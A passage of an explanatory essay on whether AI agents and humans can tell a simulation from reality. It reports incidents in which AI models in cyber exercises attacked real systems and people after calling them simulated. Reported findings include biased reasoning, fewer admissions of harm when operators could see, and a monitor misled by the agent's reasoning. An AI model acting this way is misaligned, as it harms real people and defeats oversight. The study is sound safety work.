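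This was typical. When Mythos 5 admitted some possibility of real harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, in 56% of cases it retreated to saying that everything was certainly simulated. It stopped or limited its actions in only 7%.

### Editing the transcript

An experimenter can also change what a model has seen and check whether its actions change. Anthropic edited the incident transcripts at chosen points and let the models continue from there many times. When a replay ran for several turns, a Claude model simulated the tools' replies.

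In replays of the point just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the software, it said the target might be real about 11% of the time. Signs of a real internet raised that share to about 88%, but the share of replays in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. In one replay, it wrote that it was looking at either the real repository or a very complete simulation and would proceed regardless.

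Mythos 5 changed its behavior only when Anthropic added a line to the tool's output saying that the machine was a live host on the public internet and not a replica. In replays with this line, it never published the software by its original route, but in 22% of them it looked for a simulated place to publish it. The line may also have hinted at what the experimenters wanted, because it emphatically denied that the machine was a replica.

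Without a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope, the model never stopped in the replays. When the reminder came immediately before the next action, the model stopped in 90% of replays. This fell to 55% with one turn of the model's own activity in between, and to 40% with three turns. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and saw the same pattern in the research model and Opus 4.7.

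In July, Anthropic found it encouraging that the research model had stopped on its own when it recognised a real company. But when Anthropic replayed that moment, the model gave up its attack within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If each stretch of ten actions were an independent chance to stop, half the replays would have ended within about 120 actions. If the chances are strongly correlated, the model might have continued indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which is right.

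The evidence still affected whether the model stopped. It never stopped when a made-up company name replaced the real one. When Anthropic began the model's reasoning with a statement that the company was real, the model stopped every time. It never stopped when the reasoning began with a statement that the internet was simulated.

The research model also behaved differently when Anthropic told it that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. In that variation, it always gave up within four turns of losing its original target. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to abort the task after making its target unreachable, but the command didn't work because of another fault in the set-up. It tried seven more times before its budget ran out. It never described the environment as simulated in its reasoning, but in 87% of that reasoning it treated the systems it attacked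 as part of the exercise.

### A real company, presumed willing

Opus 4.7 noticed that it had reached a real website with real users, but wrongly believed it was allowed to attack it. It assumed that the company was part of the exercise because the site was reachable and had the right name. When Anthropic asked during the attack whether the company was real, it answered yes 89% of the time. When asked whether it had permission, it answered yes 75% of the time. It thought the most likely explanation was that the company had made an arrangement with the organisers.

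Anthropic then added different pieces of information to the transcript and counted how often the model acted against the company.

| Added to the transcript | Acted against the company in any way | Did more than read data |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% | 21% |
| A record showing that the company was years old | 67% | 17% |
| A banner saying that access was not permitted | 23% | 2% |
| An operator's note prohibiting access | 0% | 0% |

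Information about permission made a large difference, but more proof that the company was real made hardly any, because Opus 4.7 already believed it was. In its reasoning, the model questioned unprompted who owned the system or who had authorised the attack in only 1.5% of replays. When Anthropic asked who had given permission and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that it had no permission.

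An agent can therefore correctly conclude that the world is real and still treat it as a game. It can also behave well without knowing whether the world is real. The Claude agent in the lunar habitat refused to shut off the air even though it hadn't decided whether the crew were real.

### The British tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident in July 2026. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the summer's incidents involved different failures. Anthropic's exercises were connected to the internet by accident, whereas AISI had opened the connection deliberately. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it did this so agents could download the tools they needed. AISI ran one exercise 122 times with seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of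 the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a real public software project and invented people to pressure the maintainer, who refused. In August, AISI could not say when the agent had understood that it was acting in the real world and called the evidence mixed.

AISI investigated further by recreating the situation in a simulation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model often gave invalid reasons for concluding that the people it targeted were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models showed similar behaviour, though less prominently.

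The researchers gave Mythos 5 a summary of its work so far, edited to say that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. According to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, this did not lower the attack rate. The newspaper adds that the model's invalid arguments always favoured a simulation. Random mistakes would sometimes have favoured reality. A strong prior that it was in a simulation could explain the one-sided mistakes, but not why the model attacked people whom it described as real.

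Anthropic published a study of the AISI runs, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), on the same day in October. In replays from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models, as Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports that a warning about harm to real people, placed in the model's notes before the attack, reduced that rate to 13%. Once the attack had begun, the model stopped on its own in 2% of replays, and explicit evidence that it was dealing with real developers raised this to 5%.

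The timing of the warnings may explain why the two organisations seem to disagree about whether warnings work. AISI put its warning into a summary of work the model had already done, and Anthropic's warning was effective only before the attack began. Infobae also reports that Mythos 5 described the project's maintainers as part of the simulation but called other users in the same conversation real people. A general belief that everything was fake would not explain this distinction.

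### Honest error, biased reading or indifference

In July, Anthropic attributed the incidents largely to honest error. It described them as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and considered it arguably reasonable for the models to believe they were in a simulation. In September, it revised this account, saying that the models had shown biased reasoning and recklessness, and that it regretted making "such strong claims about what Claude believed based solely on what Claude said".

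There is still some reason to think the models were honestly mistaken, because the prompts were false and training may have led the models to strongly expect simulations. Anthropic says that many of its training environments are simulations, so a model that assumes it is in one during training will usually be right. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model justified reckless or dishonest behaviour by saying, correctly, that a website or application was simulated. The rate fell during training, so training doesn't seem to have rewarded this excuse consistently.

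Honest error fits the research model best, because its evidence was mixed and it tried to test that evidence. But when Anthropic showed it only unambiguous evidence of a real internet, the model left the real targets alone and always began searching for others that might be simulated. This suggests it was looking for a way to continue as well as trying to find out whether its targets were real.

The case for biased reading is stronger for Mythos 5. It acknowledged possible harm less as the evidence of harm grew, and it lowered its probabilities when asked to justify its plan. The share of its answers acknowledging real harm also rose from 13% to 27% when Anthropic described the answer as a private note that operators would not see, even though the evidence about the internet was the same.

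Mythos 5 seems to have treated anything short of certainty that the environment was real as permission to continue, which is closer to recklessness than to complete indifference. A completely indifferent agent would have acted the same way whatever it believed, but the explicit statement that the host was real stopped Mythos 5 from using its original route. In five places its reasoning did set aside the question of whether the environment was real because the next step would work either way, but it was not considering a harmful action in any of them.

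Its training may have encouraged this persistence. Anthropic had prepared some impossible training tasks that rewarded the model only for accepting failure. It left them out of the final version of Mythos 5, partly because it suspected they made the model lazy, and now calls leaving them out a mistake. A version trained with more of these tasks averaged 2.8 on a 10-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Anthropic has not found a single cause for the behaviour.

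Anthropic also examined the models' activations for beliefs they had not written down. One tool, a natural language autoencoder, turns activations into a short written description. For 44 of the 234 actions in which Mythos 5 called its environment simulated, the description indicated that something was real. Using another tool, Anthropic found signs of uncertainty at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in similar text.

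This is weak evidence of a hidden belief. The autoencoder can invent things, and the other tool outputs only single words. The web pages were real, so the activations could carry traces of that even if the model drew no conclusion from them. Descriptions such as "building a justification for continuing" are also ambiguous, because the model was writing an argument for continuing. Anthropic also considers the results inconclusive.

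METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, is reviewing all four incidents. The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* describes an initial eight-week agreement in September that gave METR wide access to transcripts and staff. No findings seem to have appeared by late October.

### Looking for the mistake inside a simulation

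Anthropic built a simulated version of the exercise to see whether newer models would do the same. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 31% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%. The two newer models did so only after stating that the environment was simulated. In about three-quarters of its harmful runs, Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated. In the rest, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but described those it met there as bots or actors.

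This time the models were right that the environment was simulated. A language model had written the messages that supposedly came from people, and this may have been noticeable. A model that takes a harmful action in such a test could have correctly recognised the simulation, or it could have a bias that would lead it to call the real internet a simulation too. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend counting the action as important evidence of an alignment failure either way. This avoids having to decide what the model believed, but it may overstate the danger from models that recognise simulations well and would not have taken the action on the real internet.

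A monitor can make the same mistake. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors, itself a language model, on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions because Mythos 5's reasoning convinced it that nothing real was at stake. When the monitor saw only the messages, actions and results, without the reasoning, it flagged about half.

Testers could avoid part of the problem by renting real, ordinary servers on the public internet, having consenting colleagues run them, and leaving the agent to discover them during an exercise. If the agent then wrote that the internet was simulated, it would be wrong, and any attack it made on the servers would hurt nobody outside the test. The colleagues' consent would make the servers part of an arrangement like the one Opus 4.7 imagined, so the testers would have to show the agent a notice that access was forbidden.

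## Whether an inhabitant could ever be certain

The models that mistook the real internet for a simulation had good evidence but misread it. A better reasoner might have got the answer right, though according to an old argument, no reasoner could ever be certain that its world is real. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) gives a version of this argument for AI agents.

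"Recursive Joint Simulation in Games" studies a game in which two agents watch a simulation of themselves playing before they move. The simulated players have first watched a simulation too, and the nesting continues until the machine fails to run another one, which has a small chance of happening at each level, for example 1%. Every level looks the same from the inside, so an agent about to move should believe there is a 99% chance that it is simulated, and nothing it observes can change that figure.

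The game depends on simulations that look identical to reality. Set out in steps, the argument that this is possible, and that it rules out certainty, is as follows:

1. Everything an AI agent learns about its surroundings reaches it as a stream of bits.
2. A simulator could in principle produce any such stream.
3. If a real source and a simulated one can produce the same stream, the stream doesn't prove which of them did.

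Some people think they can rule out being simulated, because they can tell that they are conscious and they think a simulated mind would not be. Kovarik and colleagues add nothing new about humans, but they point out that an AI agent, which receives its surroundings as bits, is the same program on the same computer whether those bits come from a camera or a simulator, so there seems to be no inner difference for it to notice.

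*Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything* (2025) argues that a complete account of physics must include truths that no algorithm can derive, and concludes that it is logically impossible for our universe to be a simulation. *Provability vs. Execution* (2025) replies that such truths limit what we can know, not what a computer can run. For example, in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a simple rule, no algorithm can tell for every starting pattern whether it will die out, but the next step is easy to compute. Undecidability would rule out a simulation only if getting from one moment to the next required solving a problem that no algorithm can solve, and nobody has found a physical process that does this. Even if one existed, an agent's observations could not rule out a simulation, because they would contain only finitely many bits,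 and for any finite list of bits there is a program that prints it.

A program that prints random bits could also produce a convincing day of observations by luck, but its chance of getting even 1,000 particular bits right is 1 in $2^{1000}$. This possibility rules out certainty, but it is too unlikely to give any agent reason to worry. An agent could therefore still be almost certain that its world is real, if any simulator that is likely to exist would probably have been detected by now.

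### Answering whatever the agent asks

A recording of the real world would fool an agent that only watches. If the agent acts, the recording shows the wrong result as soon as the agent does something that nobody did when the recording was made. With ten possible actions at each step, there are $10^{100}$ sequences of 100 actions, far too many to record. A simulator has to compute only the responses to the actions the agent actually takes, but it must be able to respond to any possible action, and each response must be consistent with all the earlier ones.

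Kovarik and colleagues accept that, for some agents, it may be impossible in practice to build a simulation indistinguishable from reality. In their easy case, Alice and Bob each write a program that decides how much to give to a charity, and a trusted third party runs the programs. Each program receives only a list of numbers, so the real run is easy to imitate. If the programs instead had to make the payments from Alice's and Bob's online bank accounts, the third party would need a convincing replica of the banks' systems. Kovarik and colleagues expect the difficulty to rise sharply with the amount of interaction.

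In *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2024) raises the same problem for a simulated human world. He is answering Eric Schwitzgebel's suggestion that simulators might create a single city and fake everything beyond it. Suppose someone in New York remembers a long video call with a friend in California. Something had to produce the friend's half of the conversation, and a model good enough to avoid easy detection would be close to a full simulation of a person. The friend will also talk about other people, who may call New York themselves, so the simulation soon has to include most of the Earth.

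Nick Bostrom, whose 2003 paper started much of the modern debate, thinks simulating a convincing world could take much less computing power. In *The Simulation Argument FAQ* (2025), he suggests that simulators would fill in details only when somebody looks, as some computer games do, and that a superintelligent AI could invent what was missing and repair any inconsistencies. The simulator would still have to remember what it had invented. If an astronomer records a distant star's brightness, the next astronomer must get a reading that fits.

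An agent can make a simulator's faults harder to hide by choosing its experiments at random. Suppose a simulator responds correctly to 99% of the experiments that an agent could try. If the agent picks 500 at random, the chance that it never gets a faulty response is less than 1%. The agent still has to recognise a faulty response, which is difficult if it couldn't have worked out the right one itself.

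### Answers that are hard to fake and easy to check

Some answers, such as digital signatures, take enormous effort to produce but very little to check. A bank keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. As far as anyone knows, only someone with the private key can sign a message, but anyone with the public key can check the signature. An agent that remembers the bank's public key from its training could send the bank a fresh random number and ask for a signature. A valid reply would show that whoever built the agent's world either has the private key or is in contact with someone who does. This is a better test than checking a certificate fingerprint, as Anthropic's research model did, because a fingerprint is public and a simulator can copy it.

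However, a simulation could still pass this test. A developer could pass the number to the real bank and return its reply, so that one part of the world would be real and the rest simulated. A simulator with far more computing power than exists in our world could forge the signature. A language model would also normally run a program to check the signature, and a simulator could easily change the program's output to "valid". Only an agent that could do the arithmetic itself, without running a program, would avoid this last problem. Even then, a valid signature would limit who could be running a simulation but wouldn't rule one out.

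Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think that an advanced AI would have much more to go on. Some researchers have suggested training an AI in a small simulation, releasing it into a larger one, and repeating this until the AI can't be sure that it has ever reached the real world. It might then hesitate to seize power there. In *What if we make it think it’s in a simulation?*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the AI would see through this for three reasons:

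- The real world is large and detailed enough to explain where the AI came from. It contains evolved primates who could have built the AI, and far more computing power than the AI needs.
- Its laws of physics are simple and apply to the AI as well, whereas a video game looks like a world to which someone has added an AI.
- It reacts in ways that are hard to fake. If the AI made a superhumanly clever trade on the stock market, a billion trades of human intelligence might follow within a day. A developer could easily generate a billion stupid trades, but not a billion that respond as human minds would.

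The trading example may be weaker than it looks. If a language model could stand in for a human trader by writing 1,000 tokens per trade, a billion trades would take a trillion tokens. At a dollar per million tokens, that would cost a million dollars. A large company could afford this, though the result might not fool a superhuman trader. The point about origins is stronger, but only if the AI can examine the data centres and primates for itself, because a simulated library could contain the same history books as a real one.

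These reasons don't conflict with the input-stream argument, because Yudkowsky and Soares claim that the AI could be very confident, not that it could have proof. They grant that it might still wonder about simulators outside our universe, but they see no reason for it to think that such simulators would care how it treats us.

### When the simulator controls the agent as well

All these tests rely on something the agent brings with it, such as a remembered key, knowledge of physics or the ability to reason, and a simulator may control those too. A developer who chose the training data could have planted a false key years before the test. Bostrom suggests that simulators could edit the brain of anyone who noticed an anomaly, or rerun the world from a saved point.

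For AI agents this is already possible. Anthropic edited transcripts and replayed them many times when it investigated its models' attacks, and Heidari and colleagues changed models' activations directly. Rerunning is especially powerful because it weakens the evidence an agent gets from noticing nothing. If a simulation is so poor that an agent exposes it in 999 runs out of 1,000, noticing nothing in a single run would favour reality by a factor of 1,000. But if the developer discards every run in which the agent notices something and keeps trying until one passes, each simulation will eventually contain an agent that has noticed nothing, so noticing nothing no longer favours reality.

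Chalmers prefers to treat mind control as a separate problem, since it could also happen to someone in an unsimulated world. He compares it to Descartes's demon, which could make us doubt that two plus three is five, and he considers this kind of doubt particularly hard to defeat. But the doubt gives us no special reason to think we are in a simulation. It also undermines the input-stream argument, because an agent that can't trust its own reasoning can't rely on the argument's three steps.

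### Looking for a grid in cosmic rays

People have proposed ways to test whether our universe is simulated. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of possible signs of advanced civilisations, lists what to look for: the limits of a finite grid, rounding errors in the laws of physics, and shortcuts that save computing power and would appear to us as quantum effects.

The most detailed proposal looks for a grid. Physicists who calculate the strong nuclear force, which holds protons and neutrons together, replace continuous space and time with a lattice of separate points. Beane, Davoudi and Savage (2012), in *Constraints on the Universe as a Numerical Simulation*, asked what we would observe if our universe ran on a cubic lattice of this kind. A particle's energy $E$ would then depend on its direction. For one kind of massless particle with momentum $k$, in units where the speed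 of light and the reduced Planck constant are both 1,

$$\sinh^2\frac{bE}{2}=\sin^2\frac{bk_x}{2}+\sin^2\frac{bk_y}{2}+\sin^2\frac{bk_z}{2}$$

where $b$ is the distance between neighbouring points. When $k$ is much smaller than $1/b$, this becomes the ordinary rule $E=k$, which is the same in every direction. At $k=1/b$, a particle moving along an axis of the lattice has about 2.6% less energy than one with the same momentum moving along the diagonal of a cube. At a hundredth of that momentum, the difference is only about 3 parts in a million.

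The effect would therefore be clearest in cosmic rays, particles from space with the highest energies ever observed. Ordinary physics predicts that they become rare above about $10^{20}$ electronvolts, because more energetic ones lose energy by colliding with the faint radiation left over from the Big Bang. A lattice with spacing $b$ would also limit their energy, to about $1/b$. Observers have detected cosmic rays almost up to the predicted limit, so $b$ can't be larger than about $10^{-12}$ femtometres, roughly a trillionth of the width of a proton. If $b$ is close to this value, the directions of the most energetic rays should show the symmetry of a cube, but if the lattice is much finer, the collisions keep the rays below the energies that would reveal it.

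The proposal assumes simulators who work much as physicists did in early lattice calculations, with a classical computer, a cubic grid and the least computationally demanding method available. Beane and colleagues admit that probably only the very earliest simulations of a universe would be so crude. Bostrom objects that superintelligent simulators would have little reason to use this technique, and that a uniform grid across the whole observable universe would be hugely wasteful. He expects them to generate plausible impressions for the inhabitants instead. All tests of this kind work only if the simulator has limited computing power. Houman Owhadi, a mathematician who has proposed five quantum experiments to detect such a simulator, says in Scientific American's *Do We Live in a Simulation?* (2020) that nobody could detect one with unlimited computing power.

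Zohreh Davoudi said that telescopes had not found any preferred direction. Finding one wouldn't prove that we live in a simulation, she said, because an unsimulated universe could have a lattice too. An inhabitant of a physics engine who finds that friction is weaker along the diagonals has the same difficulty. Kipping (2020) makes the general argument in *A Bayesian Approach to the Simulation Argument* that simulated people have never experienced an unsimulated world, so they can't judge which phenomena would be impossible there.

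In *Can We Prove the World Isn't a Simulation?*, a Nautilus excerpt from his book *Reality+*, Chalmers imagines much stronger evidence, in which simulators turn the Sydney Harbour Bridge upside down in mid-air and show us their source code. He would probably be convinced, but he points out that all-powerful wizards in an unsimulated world could stage the same display. An inhabitant therefore can't be certain of living in a simulation, or of not living in one.

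### The energy a simulated Earth would need

In *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*, Vazza (2025) argues that our universe can't be a simulation run in a universe like it, because the computer would need too much energy. He considers simulating the whole visible universe, only the Earth, and the Earth at the lowest resolution that fits observations of high-energy neutrinos. He finds that each would need an impossible or astronomically large amount of energy or power.

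Physics limits how much information an object can hold, and for something with the Earth's size and mass the limit is about $10^{75}$ bits. Erasing one bit takes a minimum amount of energy, which depends on temperature. By a rough calculation, erasing all those bits once at 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, the temperature of empty space, would take more energy than converting 100,000 Suns entirely into energy would release.

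Bostrom replies that Vazza misses the point, because a simulation only has to look right to the people inside it. *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis* also says that Vazza doesn't address Bostrom's basic premise. Vazza's low-resolution Earth partly answers this by leaving out a great deal of detail, but it still has to calculate physics finely enough to account for the neutrinos. Bostrom's simulators could instead make up the detector readings, which would take very little energy. The energy argument is therefore strong only against a simulator that calculates our physics rather than just our observations.

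Vazza's argument covers only simulators whose physics resembles ours. He acknowledges that a universe with very different properties could run a simulation of this one. We can't estimate how likely such a universe is, since all our measurements come from our own.

### Where the odds come from

If a simulated world and a real one would give us the same observations, the likelihood ratio is 1 and our conclusion depends entirely on the odds we started with. Bostrom's argument is an attempt to say something about those odds. It concludes that at least one of three statements is true:

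- Civilisations like ours almost always die out before they can simulate their ancestors.
- Civilisations that could run many such simulations almost never do.
- We are almost certainly living in a simulation.

If the first two are false, simulated people with experiences like ours vastly outnumber unsimulated ones, and we can't tell which group we belong to. The argument doesn't establish which of the three is true. Bostrom gives the third a "substantial probability" but prefers not to put a number on it.

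Kipping, an astronomer, did calculate a number. He combined the first two statements into one hypothesis, that nobody runs such simulations, and gave it a probability of one half. The other half went to the hypothesis that a single real civilisation gives rise to $N$ simulated worlds, counting simulations within simulations. The chance that we are simulated is then

$$\frac12\times\frac{N}{N+1}$$

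With 1,000 simulated worlds, the chance that we are simulated is 49.95%, and it stays below 50% however many there are. The result hardly changes if we take into account that we haven't yet created such a simulation. If we did create one, the hypothesis that nobody does would be false, and the chance that we are simulated would rise to nearly 100%.

Bostrom told Scientific American that Kipping's calculation doesn't conflict with his argument, but he objected to its equal starting probabilities. He said one could instead give each of his three statements a third, which would make the chance about 33%, or get any other result by dividing up the possibilities differently. Chalmers gets a much lower figure using assumptions meant to satisfy a sceptic. If there is a 10% chance that conscious, humanlike simulations are possible and an independent 10% chance that civilisations would create many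 of them, there is still a 1% chance that most humanlike beings are simulated. The three figures differ because of their assumptions, not because of any observation, so Bostrom's objection seems right. Kipping thinks we should prefer the simplest explanation, which would favour an unsimulated world.

An AI agent can be in a better position than we are to judge whether it is in a simulation, because developers do run simulations of it and could tell it how many. If one in every hundred of its sessions is a test, it can start from odds of 99 to 1 that its current session is real. Kovarik and colleagues note that an agent could also know all about its developers, their computers and their tests, and be unsure only about which session it is in, whereas we would have to change our whole picture of the world if we discovered that we were simulated.

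### Whether a simulated world would be unreal

Chalmers argues that discovering we live in a simulation would overturn fewer of our beliefs than we might expect. A perfect simulation still contains tables and spoons, but they consist of bits, much as ours turned out to consist of atoms. On this view, most of what its inhabitants believe is true, including everyday beliefs such as that there is a spoon in the drawer.

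Schneider, in *Illusory world skepticism* (2024), accepts that simulated objects are real in this sense but argues that a simulated world can still be an illusion. She imagines Pandora, a superintelligent AI that creates a world to deceive its inhabitants and gives it made-up laws, a fake history and an invented religion. She thinks we should take this possibility seriously because, if we are in a simulation, its creator is probably a superintelligent AI, and today's AI systems already deceive people, though she says the probability may not reach ten percent.

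Chalmers replies that Pandora may intend to deceive the inhabitants and fail. The made-up laws differ from those of Pandora's own world, but they are the actual laws of the simulation. A physicist there who measures the strength of gravity gets the right answer, because physicists there are talking about the simulated world. Chalmers agrees that a simulation can contain many local illusions, such as misinformation, just as an ordinary world can, but he doubts that everything in it could be an illusion.

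Fake history is a harder case for Chalmers than fake laws. Suppose the world Pandora simulates began last Tuesday, with ready-made ruins and memories of a war. The inhabitants' beliefs about gravity are true, but their belief that the war took place is false, because it didn't happen in their world or in Pandora's. Chalmers' own argument about the resources a simulation needs gives some reassurance, because the obvious way to produce detailed memories is to simulate the events. He also notes that a large simulation may contain billions of people and a tiny one only one or two. Even if there were a million tiny simulations for every large one, about a thousand times as many people would live in the large ones. He still allows a chance of at least one in ten that, if we are simulated, our simulation is a small one.

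The dispute matters less for an agent whose goals lie outside its world. Kovarik and colleagues assume that their agents care only about what happens in reality, so they value a simulated move only for its effect on the real game. An email that an agent sends in a test environment may be real in Chalmers' sense, but it won't reach anyone the agent meant to warn in the outside world.
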